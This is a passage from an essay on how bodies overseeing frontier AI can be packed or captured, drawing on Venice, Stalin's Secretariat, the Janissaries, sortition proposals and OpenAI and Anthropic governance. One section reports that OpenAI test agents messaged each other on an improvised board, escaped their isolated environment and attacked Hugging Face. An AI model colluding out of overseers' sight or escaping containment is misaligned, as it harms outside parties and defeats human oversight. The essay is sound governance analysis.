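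Expiring certificates can also leave nobody in charge. If the issuing office refused to recognise any successor, an AI body could be left leaderless, as Yugoslavia was in May 1991, with its systems still running and no one entitled to stop them. It would therefore be sensible to let several people outside the body order a temporary pause even after every member's certificate has expired. During the pause, the servers could keep essential services running but block the training of new models and changes to the spec until the new members had taken over.

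An expired certificate does not stop a member who has already copied the model to other computers, since those computers need not check the date. Technicians could also change the clock on the servers or install software that skips the check. One member whose term had ended would have trouble persuading them to do this, but a whole body that had decided to stay in office might order it as an emergency measure. The expiry dates would then stop the body only if the technicians refused.

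## Who chooses the members and who can remove them

A chair who picks every new member can leave office on time and still control the body. Expiring credentials don't prevent this, because each loyal successor holds a valid certificate. The power to dismiss members has a similar effect, since members who could lose their seats over a vote have a reason to vote as they are told.

### Why a common appointer defeats a high threshold

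The earlier table of voting thresholds is based on the assumption that each of ten members has an independent 10% chance of joining a plot. Under that assumption, a higher threshold makes a successful plot much less likely.

Suppose there is also a 1% chance that one person has filled all ten seats with loyalists, who would give that person's plot enough votes under any rule. The total risk is then 1% plus 99% of the risk with independent members. That is 1.015% if six votes are needed and 1.000% if all ten are. Requiring unanimity instead of six votes therefore barely reduces the risk, and it still blocks most of the body's useful decisions.

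Dividing the appointments helps much more. Suppose five institutions each appoint two members, and each institution has an independent 1% chance of being under the plotter's control. Members appointed by the other institutions still each have a 10% chance of joining the plot. The plotter then gets six votes about once in 2,000 times, 20 times less often than with a single appointer. Raising the threshold to eight votes reduces this to about once in 300,000. A high threshold is therefore worth its drawbacks only if different people control the seats.

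This calculation depends on the institutions being independent. Yugoslavia's presidency had eight separate appointers on paper, but Milošević's allies controlled four of them.

### Five ways to fill the seats

| Selection rule | Main attraction | Who could pack the body |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by one executive | Fast, and voters know whom to blame | The executive |
| Appointment by several institutions | No single appointer has a majority | A party or leader who controls most of the institutions |
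| Election | Members answer to the public | Whoever controls the nominations, the campaign or the count |
| Co-optation (members choose new members) | Members can recognise expertise and resist outside pressure | Any faction that gains a majority |
| Sortition (choice by lot) | Nobody can promise a seat to an ally | Whoever decides who is eligible or runs the draw |

Electing the members could let a small organised group win every seat, even though election seems the most democratic choice. Few people would follow a contest for seats on a technical committee, and such a group can win when few people vote. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because turnout was low (Frazier, 2026, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*). An AI developer could be such a group, and it could also give its preferred candidates the best campaign advice that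 AI can produce.

Co-optation, in which members choose their own successors, protects a majority's control whether that majority is good or bad. If a ten-member body replaces one member every two months, a faction of six chooses every newcomer and holds all ten seats within twenty months. OpenAI's nonprofit board and the trustees who elect part of Anthropic's board both choose their own successors, so the quality of their first members matters a great deal.

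The size of the body matters most when its members are chosen by lot. Suppose 40% of citizens admire a politician who wants to control the AI. A fair draw of ten people would give the politician's admirers a majority 17% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a draw of 100. However, a body of 100 cannot easily keep secrets or meet at an hour's notice.

### The power to dismiss

A president who appoints only two of ten members could still steer the other eight by threatening to dismiss them. The threat doesn't always work. General Gordon, for example, refused to help Pinochet on the night of the plebiscite, even though Pinochet could dismiss him.

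Dismissals also reduce the number of votes needed for a majority. Suppose a plotter has three supporters in a body of ten that decides by a majority of its sitting members. If the plotter can dismiss five opponents, the three supporters become a majority of the remaining five. An appointer who leaves seats empty can get the same result without dismissing anyone. A charter can prevent both by requiring a fixed number of votes, such as six, however many seats are vacant. The plotter would then have to fill the empty seats with supporters.

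Giving appointment and removal to different institutions would therefore be safer. For example, a legislature might appoint members, while only a court could dismiss them, for reasons set out in the charter. Someone who had no part in the dismissal should choose the replacement. In an emergency, a few members or an outside official could suspend a member's access to the AI for two weeks, but the suspended member would keep their seat and vote. This would stop a member caught tampering with the system, and it would give a faction little help in winning a vote.

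### How Venice elected its doge

*How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019) describes almost a century of changes to the way Venice chose its head of state. After Doge Vitale II Michiel was assassinated in 1172, eleven electors appointed by the Great Council took over the vote from a popular assembly. From 1178 the Great Council named four men, who chose forty electors to elect the doge. The forty tied in 1229, so the Venetians added another elector. In 1268 they added the drawing of lots, and they kept this procedure until the Republic fell in 1797.

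| Round | What happened | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lot picked 30 members of the Great Council aged 30 or over | None |
| 2 | A lot reduced the 30 to 9 | None |
| 3 | The 9 elected a committee of 40 | 7 of 9 for each person |
| 4 | A lot reduced the 40 to 12 | None |
| 5 | The 12 elected a committee of 25 | 9 of 12 for each person |
| 6 | A lot reduced the 25 to 9 | None |
| 7 | The 9 elected a committee of 45 | 7 of 9 for each person |
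| 8 | A lot reduced the 45 to 11 | None |
| 9 | The 11 elected the final 41 electors | 9 of 11 for each person |
| 10 | The 41 elected the doge | 25 of 41 |

The lots made it hard to know in advance whom to bribe. The elections between the lots let the nobles use their judgement about one another. Requiring large majorities prevented a faction with a bare majority of a committee from choosing the next committee alone.

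Other rules made it even harder to rig the result. No family could have more than one member on a committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote. Campaigning was a crime. The electors had to live in a wing of the doge's palace, with its windows boarded over, until they had finished. Even so, the first nine rounds took only three days on average. The longest final round, in 1618, lasted 30 days.

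### What the procedure protected against

In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) studied the procedure as a possible way for computers in a network to choose a leader when an attacker may have corrupted some of them. They assumed that two factions competed and nobody changed sides. They also assumed that if neither faction had enough approvals to choose the next committee, the two would divide its seats in proportion to their strength.

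Their formula for a large electorate gives these chances of electing a faction's candidate:

| Faction's share of the electorate | Under simple majority | Under the Venetian procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 0% | 7% |
| 30% | 0% | 19% |
| 40% | 0% | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 93% |

The Venetian procedure protected against a corrupt majority but gave corrupt minorities a chance. Someone who had bought 60% of the voters would be certain to win under simple majority but would fail a third of the time in Venice. Someone who had bought only 30% would have no chance under simple majority but almost one chance in five in Venice.

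Venice could accept this because strict laws limited what the doge could do and the Council of Ten could act against him. The same odds would be alarming for a post that gave one person control of a frontier AI system, but drawing lots is safer when it fills one seat among many.

The procedure also encouraged compromise. In an electorate of 480, the size of the Great Council in 1268, a minority of 138 had a better than even chance of reaching a committee where neither side had enough approvals and the two had to negotiate. Mowbray and Gollmann also calculated that if a winning candidate shared a fixed reward among his supporters, the average gain per supporter would be highest in a faction of 357, about three-quarters of the electorate. This was a reason to build broad alliances.

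Most of the election's complexity added little. A faction of at least 43 that won seven of the nine places in the second round could fill every later committee with its own people. Mowbray and Gollmann found that a version with seven rounds gave almost the same results as the full procedure. They suspect that the long ritual was partly "security theatre", a public show that the nobles took the election seriously and would accept the winner. That may have been useful in a region where disputes between noble families had ruined other cities.

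When Venice elected a doge, a noble at first drew the lots. From 1328 a boy drew them instead. On election day the youngest member of the doge's inner council left St Mark's Basilica and took the first boy he saw. As Mowbray and Gollmann point out, a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and arranged for him to be the first one the councillor saw. A modern body could combine random numbers from several rival institutions. The result is random if at least one institution is honest and none can see the others' numbers before committing to its own.

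**Tactical voting.** Francesco Foscari, an outsider, was elected doge of Venice in 1423 after his votes rose from 17 of 41 in the ninth ballot of the final round to 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly backed a candidate nobody wanted, drawn other electors to Foscari as the lesser evil, and then suddenly switched to him themselves. The Council of Ten later forced him from office.

Only members of Venice's Great Council could take part in electing the doge, and from 1297 membership became largely hereditary. Of the 75 doges elected under the procedure, 70 came from families that already had a seat in 1297. Drawing lots protected noble families from one another, but other Venetians had no say in the choice. An AI oversight body chosen by lot only from people the developers had approved would have the same flaw.

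Drawing lots did not produce stability everywhere. In 1528 Genoa adopted an elaborate mixture of votes, nominations and lots, meant to represent 28 groups of nobles equally. Molinari simulated the rounds in *Much ado about nothing* and found the system heavily biased. It also failed to bring the nobles the harmony they wanted. Anyone designing such a scheme should simulate it before adopting it, which is now easy.

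### Stalin's control of appointments

In 1922 the Soviet Communist Party still had a collective leadership. A small committee, the Politburo, made the main decisions, and its members could argue freely until a majority had formed. In April the party's larger Central Committee made Joseph Stalin its General Secretary. Pravda's notice, *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922), was brief because the job looked like routine administration. He would run the Secretariat, which kept the party's records and assigned its officials.

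*The Origins of the Stalinist Bureaucracy* (Podsheldolkin, 1991) uses secret party archives to trace what the office did next. In 1922 the office's instructors inspected more than two-thirds of the regional organisations and proposed changes, which the local committees almost always accepted. In August a new rule required higher bodies to approve the secretaries who ran the party in each district and province. Of the 191 people who served as provincial secretaries between summer 1922 and autumn 1923, only 97 had been elected. The centre had "recommended" or appointed the rest.

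These officials had a lot to lose. A regional secretary's basic salary was 43 roubles a month when the average wage was under 7, and party officials also received extra food, free housing and medical care. The Secretariat sent out instructions that began "The Central Committee decided", usually without consulting the committee's members. The staff of an AI oversight body could also issue instructions in its name without consulting its members if nobody compared those instructions with the record of its votes.

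In *The Twelfth Congress of the R.C.P. (B.)*, Stalin (1923) presented control over staffing as a way to make the government work. He compared the state to a well-designed car with some bad parts, the officials who "are not our men". He described an industrial office that worked much better after investigators cut its staff from about 2,000 to 170. His complaint about waste may well have been fair, which made it harder to object to the remedy.

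*Stalin as General Secretary* (Harris, 2005) summarises the usual explanation of Stalin's rise, which historians call a "circular flow of power". In this account, Stalin appointed local secretaries and kept them in their posts, and in return they voted for him at party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the Politburo, so Stalin's appointees helped to choose the people who were supposed to control him.

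Stalin's rivals also helped him remove one another. Siegelbaum describes in *Lenin's Succession* how Stalin first allied with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, then defeated those two in 1926 and turned on another ally, Nikolai Bukharin, in 1928. Zinoviev and Kamenev either did not see that they would be next or feared Trotsky more.

Gregory's *Bolshevik Discourse Before and After* shows the change by comparing transcripts of two Politburo meetings. At the first, in September 1927, Trotsky and Zinoviev openly insulted Stalin. When Stalin predicted that the opposition would probably not have a single delegate at the coming congress, Trotsky replied, "Evidently." By about December 1930, Stalin largely had his way in the Politburo, and its formal voting rules no longer mattered. At the second meeting, in November 1932, officials stood accused of criticising him in private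 homes.

**The case that appointments mattered less.** Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, finds very little archival evidence that Stalin chose people for their personal loyalty. The party had grown from about 20,000 members in early 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s, and the overworked Secretariat mostly assigned officials "completely blindly". Local secretaries had their own reasons to support the leadership. When Trotsky demanded elections to every party committee and an end to appointments from above in 1923, many secretaries thought this would worsen the infighting that already paralysed their organisations.

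Harris's objection is serious, because Podsheldolkin's figures show that the centre filled many posts but not why it chose each person. But the objection also widens the danger for an oversight body, because an appointer may not need to find loyalists. People appointed from above may defend the appointment system, and whoever runs it, because they could lose their jobs in free elections.

Enlarging the leadership would not have solved this. Lenin (1922), in notes he dictated while seriously ill, proposed expanding the Central Committee to 50 or 100 members, many of them ordinary workers, to reduce the danger of a split. The committee did grow over the next few years, but adding seats weakens a faction only if someone outside it chooses the new members.

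### Relatives, fellow believers and foreigners

Rulers who distrust ordinary appointees often choose people whose background seems to guarantee loyalty, as Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Asad did. Shared origins can give such people a strong reason to preserve the regime, but not necessarily its current leader. Asad's own brother tried to take power from him.

The Ottoman sultans tried recruiting outsiders instead. From the late fourteenth century they built up the Janissaries, an infantry corps that came to rely on a levy of Christian boys, mostly from the Balkans. Officials took the boys from their families, converted them to Islam and trained them as the sultan's slaves. At first, Janissaries could not marry, so they had no sons to promote and no powerful relatives at court, and they seemed to have nobody to serve but the sultan.

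The Janissaries soon had allies in one another. The corps revolted in 1446, less than a century after its traditional founding date. In 1622 Janissaries overthrew Osman II, who was thought to be planning to replace them, and he was dead within days. They helped depose Mustafa II in 1703 and Selim III in 1807, after Selim had started building a modern army. By then Janissaries could marry, enrol their sons and practise trades, so they had the local interests that their recruitment had once excluded. The corps had grown from about 1,000 men in 1400 to 135,000 in 1826, when Mahmud II destroyed it and thousands of people died.

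The history of Egypt's Mamluks suggests that keeping the Janissaries separate from society would not have made them obedient. The Mamluks were also slave soldiers of foreign origin, and in 1250 they killed their sultan and took power. They generally remained outsiders by importing new slave recruits instead of passing their rank to their sons, and they ruled until 1517.

Soldiers recruited from abroad arrive without local allies, which is useful at first, but they come to share a barracks, a salary and a fear of losing both. An AI oversight body staffed entirely by academics from other countries might likewise begin with few ties to the developer and later defend its own budget and powers as a group. Recruiting members from several backgrounds would make it harder for them to develop a shared interest, though they might also take longer to trust each other in an emergency.

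Some historians see the later Janissaries as a useful check on the sultans, since they could resist a ruler on behalf of the craftsmen and traders among them. Even on that view, the check worked because the corps had become independent of the sultans, who had intended it to depend on them.

### Citizens chosen by lot to govern AI

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, wants people chosen by lot to help govern AI. By November 2021 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies on subjects including abortion, drug policy and climate change. The technologist Aviv Ovadya has made a similar case to AI companies. According to Equality by Lot's *Ovadya*, the members would receive pay, access to experts and help from neutral facilitators.

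The most specific plan is Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council, proposed in June 2026. It would work like this:

1. A lottery selects a representative group of 100 people from across the United States for two-year terms.
2. They spend three months learning about AI and about constitutions for AI models, which are model specs by another name. Experts from government and industry write the training materials.
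3. AI developers, research organisations and members of the public submit constitutions. A public submission needs 100,000 signatures.
4. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, analyses the submissions for gaps and risks.
5. The council selects three constitutions, which stay in force for two years unless new AI capabilities require a review.
6. Developers who want federal contracts must train their models to follow one of the three. Others may ignore them.

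The council would be very hard to pack. A president could not reserve seats for allies, and a company would not know whom to influence until after the draw. Members would not owe favors to campaign donors or need to win re-election. They would also have no say over compute or access to unrestricted models, so even a corrupt majority could not directly seize an AI system. But it could approve a constitution with a weak clause against power grabs.

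Most members would know little about AI when they joined, so they would depend on the people who briefed them. The companies whose models they would regulate would help write their training materials, which CAISI would probably compile and vet. CAISI could also recommend a review of the council's choices and suggest amendments. Frazier would not let CAISI select the constitutions, but it would help decide what the members knew about each one. Someone who controlled CAISI could therefore influence the council without choosing any of its members. Giving the council its own budget for advisers, including critics of the industry and of the government, could make it less dependent on CAISI and the companies.

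**Members chosen by lot may lack expertise.** Xenophon reports that Socrates' accuser charged him with teaching that it was foolish to choose officials by lot, when nobody would choose a ship's pilot that way. Equality by Lot's *Venice and Why Sortition is Not Enough* (2018) treats this objection as powerful and presents Venice's mixture of lots and elections as an improvement on Athens. The objection applies less to Frazier's council than to a body that would have to decide overnight whether a model was dangerous, because choosing whose instructions an AI should follow is largely a question of values, which 100 citizens have as good a claim to decide as 100 engineers.

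A lottery protects members from bribes and threats only until the result is known. The council's members would live at home for two years, unlike Venice's electors, who spent days behind boarded windows. If a simple majority decided, someone who wanted a particular constitution would need to win over 51 members, and could offer them jobs, threaten their relatives or use AI to tailor an argument to each person. Most citizens' assemblies give advice and then dissolve, so they provide little evidence of how members would cope with binding power over an industry worth trillions of dollars. Keeping members' names secret would make them harder to bribe, but the public could then not check who was making the decisions.

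A body could combine random selection with expertise by having citizens drawn by lot choose the experts. For example, a panel of 45 citizens might meet for a week and approve 30 qualified candidates, each with the support of at least three-quarters of the panel. A second lottery would then pick ten of the 30 to serve. Nobody would have long to influence the 45 citizens, because their names would not be known until they were drawn. A faction that got a few allies onto the list of 30 could not be sure that any would be picked. Whoever decided which candidates were qualified would still have considerable power, so several institutions should each be able to add names.

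### Screening for character

There seems to be no good evidence that anyone can reliably screen out candidates who want power too much. Employers use integrity tests to predict theft and rule-breaking at work, with modest success at best. Seizing a state is far rarer than workplace theft, so researchers have too few cases to learn which answers or traits predict it, and a capable plotter would prepare for the test.

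Even a very good test could flag many more honest candidates than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 candidates would misuse the AI to seize power. The test catches 8 of them but also flags 10% of the honest candidates, which is 99 people. More than nine in ten of those it flags are innocent. Only about 0.2% of those who pass would misuse the AI, down from 1% of all candidates. That reduction would be worthwhile if there were plenty of good candidates, but no known test is nearly that accurate.

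Screening creates another way to pack the body. A committee that can reject anyone for a suspicious personality can reject the appointer's critics without giving any further reason. A narrower check is easier to defend. It could cover financial interests, past abuses of office and retaliation against whistleblowers, which all leave records that a candidate can dispute.

How someone behaves in the job is probably better evidence than any interview. Lenin took part in the unanimous vote that made Stalin General Secretary in April 1922. By December he had seen enough to write that Stalin had "unlimited authority concentrated in his hands" and might not always use it cautiously. In January 1923 Lenin added that Stalin was too rude for the post and suggested replacing him with someone more tolerant and loyal.

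The Central Committee heard these notes in May 1924, a few months after Lenin's death. Siegelbaum recounts that Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev were by then allied against Trotsky and sidetracked the question. Stalin kept his post, and in 1936 he had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot.

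## Formal authority and actual control in today's AI bodies

Formal authority is the right to make a decision. A body has actual control only if people carry out its decisions and nobody reverses them by another route. The Soviet Central Committee could have removed Stalin in 1924, but by the late 1930s its members had no realistic way to use that right. OpenAI and Anthropic already have bodies with formal authority over frontier AI, and the US government created its own arrangements in 2026, so we can check how much control each has.

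In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained one reason why formal authority and actual control can differ. In their model, a boss who knows too little to judge a proposal accepts a better-informed subordinate's recommendation, as long as their interests are similar enough. Suppose a board learns enough to judge for itself in 20% of cases, while the managers do so in 90%. The managers' choice then prevails in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases, although the board could legally overrule every one of them. The model assumes that subordinates obey once the board has decided, but they didn't at OpenAI in 2023.

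### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled the whole company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but no investor could vote for directors, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Three directors worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

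- **17 November.** Sutskever and the three outsiders, four votes out of six, dismissed Altman and took Brockman off the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft heard only shortly before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned from the company.
- **19 November.** Talks about Altman's return failed. The board replaced Murati, who had sided with Altman, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.
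- **20 November.** Employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.
- **21 November.** The board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

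Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's theory of purges predicts that a group of six equal members who can expel each other by majority will shrink to four, the number left on OpenAI's board on 17 November. But the theory covers only power within the group, and outsiders held most of the power in this dispute. Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, had not yet paid all the money it had promised, and held a licence to use OpenAI's technology. By offering jobs to the staff, it could have rebuilt much of the company without the board's permission. Investors were also about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

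### A failed check on a leader, or a successful check on a board

Many critics of OpenAI think a check on its leader failed. The company's structure was meant to let directors with a duty to the public remove a chief executive they no longer trusted. When they fired Sam Altman, people with billions of dollars at stake reversed the decision within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in a 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is right, Altman had kept the directors from doing their job even before they tried and failed to remove him.

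But one can also see the staff as a successful check on the board. Four people tried to remove Altman without explaining what he had done wrong, and the employees whose work they needed refused to cooperate, as General Matthei refused to help Pinochet. If the four had been plotting to seize OpenAI's models, the public would have been glad that four votes were not enough. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Altman rejoined the board the same day.

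These readings are hard to choose between because a staff revolt can stop a good board as easily as a bad one. The employees may have thought the directors were reckless, but many also stood to make a lot of money if Altman returned. We can't tell from the signatures how much each motive mattered.

The episode is strong evidence that a small board cannot run a company on its legal powers alone when the staff and the main supplier support someone else. It is weaker evidence that the board was bound to lose, because the directors had not prepared a public case, secured the support of their interim chief executive or won over Microsoft. In Naunihal Singh's terms, they failed to look like the winners. Once about 500 people had signed the letter, the rest of the staff could see which side would probably win.

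AI could change who wins such a dispute. If AI systems did most of the staff's work, 700 resignations would matter much less, and the winner would be whoever could still give the systems orders and pay for the computers. That might be a board with good reason to dismiss its chief executive, or a chief executive the board had already dismissed.

### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the foundation held 26% of the shares on that date, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's control comes from rights that no other shareholder has, so it does not depend on the 26% stake.

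California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the change. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of a year and a half and extensive negotiations. The two states' attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who had opposed the restructuring, compares with what OpenAI has done since. The most important terms are these:

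- The foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards for a model and can stop its release.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore investors' profits.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell or merge material assets, or create new shares that vote on directors.
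- The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any weakening of its own rights.

These terms improve on OpenAI's first restructuring plan, as the same campaigners acknowledged in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). They also give a future board written promises that an outside official can enforce, which the directors of 2023 lacked. Voters elect both attorneys general, so this chain of guardians ends with voters, as Hurwicz would want.

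**The OpenAI Foundation supervises the company, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board.** At first the only exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The foundation later added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers. The agreement required the foundation to add, within a year, a second director who sat only on its own board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, filled that place on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, two of the foundation's 11 directors are now outside the company's board.

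The foundation would need six votes to replace the company's board, and at least four of them would therefore have to come from that board's own members, one of whom is Altman. They might still do it, since a director can vote to remove colleagues. But the arrangement does not give them the separate information, staff and loyalties they would need to be an effective check on the company.

The foundation also has a lot to lose if the company does badly, because its wealth comes mainly from its stake in OpenAI. It is now the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. Delaying an important model could reduce the money it has for medical research and its other causes. A director could therefore sincerely believe that a release would do more good than a delay, which is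 how cultural capture often works.

### How much the safety committee controls

OpenAI's safety committee has become more independent since its creation. In May 2024, OpenAI put Altman on the first version, which could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Morris (2024) reported that he left that September. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's authority works, although OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or for how long.

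A serious failure that summer raised doubts about how much the committee knows. During a test, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's own reports and the press:

1. By May, AI agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. A team noticed but did not understand how much it mattered.
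2. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
3. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
4. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise for a week that its models were responsible, and found out only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

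Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard any of these warnings. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". The committee may still have help, because the company must provide staff and resources under an agreement it has not published. If it has none, it is like the board in Aghion and Tirole's model that learns enough to judge only 20% of cases.

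The attack also exposed a possible gap in the committee's powers. Its clearest power is to stop a release, but OpenAI was not releasing the models that attacked Hugging Face. The committee also oversees development, but OpenAI has not explained which internal decisions need the committee's approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a new central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This will help only if the people entitled to give that order know something is wrong.

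Christiano's appointment should make the committee better informed. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, and the OpenAI Foundation notes that he also advises the federal agency that tests frontier models, where he will now recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The government will therefore lose some of his expertise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could start to meet that standard by publishing when the committee has intervened and how the company responded.

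### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave people outside the company the power to choose directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees who own no shares in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains the original design, in which special Class T shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. They now elect four of seven. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, confirms that the Trust can also remove the directors it elects.

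Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. In late October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Bernanke and Stubbs had joined within the previous five months, so half the trustees were new when Anthropic went public.

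The Trust shares power with Anthropic's seven founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single Class F share, owned by a company the founders control, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. The founders use it to elect the other three directors. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

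A single vacancy can erase a one-seat majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the Trust's four seats on the board had been empty since a director resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust therefore had the right to elect a majority but did not have one. The trustees could fill the empty seat, but had not done so by late October.

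Another rule limits the Trust even when every seat is full. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that one of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the Trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

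If the trustees decided that Anthropic's leaders had become dangerous and wanted a board that would dismiss them, they could count on at most three seats. The founders would elect another three, and the employees might choose the seventh director, who would cast the deciding vote. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That is true of a contest over the designated seat, but a director the employees chose might still vote against the founders.

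Anthropic's rules in effect let employees do by vote what OpenAI's employees had to do in November 2023 by threatening to resign. If the trustees go wrong, staff can resist without destroying the company, and trustees who know a vote may follow have a reason to explain themselves. But the vote has the same weakness as the OpenAI employees' letter, because employees own shares, work for the people whose future they would be deciding, and may hear the company's side of the dispute first.

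**Changing the Trust.** *Who controls powerful AI?* also quotes Anthropic as saying that it planned for a future without the Trust's share in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the current structure, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust and that the details were unclear. According to loops, the company's charter doesn't let anyone convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one without the Trust's consent, so any way around the trustees must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, made the same complaint two weeks later. Without the agreement, outsiders can't tell who could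 dismiss the Trust, so they can't judge how secure it is.

The trustees also do not run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the board and have a right to advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If they disliked a change to Claude's constitution, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

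**Suppliers without votes.** Large partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Anthropic shares that carry no votes, and Anthropic's founders and trustees can ignore them in a board election. But a partner can have influence without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google could still provide Anthropic with another $10 billion after the November 2026 share sale, subject to conditions. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) adds that Google can make some of its funding depend on revenue targets. If the Trust's directors halted an important model for six months, Anthropic might miss such a target, and its lenders would have a strong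 say in what happened next.

No public record shows the trustees removing a director against the founders' wishes or forcing the company to stop a model. They may never have needed to, or they may have influenced decisions in private. Without such a record, the Trust is less tested than OpenAI's safety committee, which has at least delayed some models, and much less than OpenAI's old board.

### The US government's arrangements in 2026

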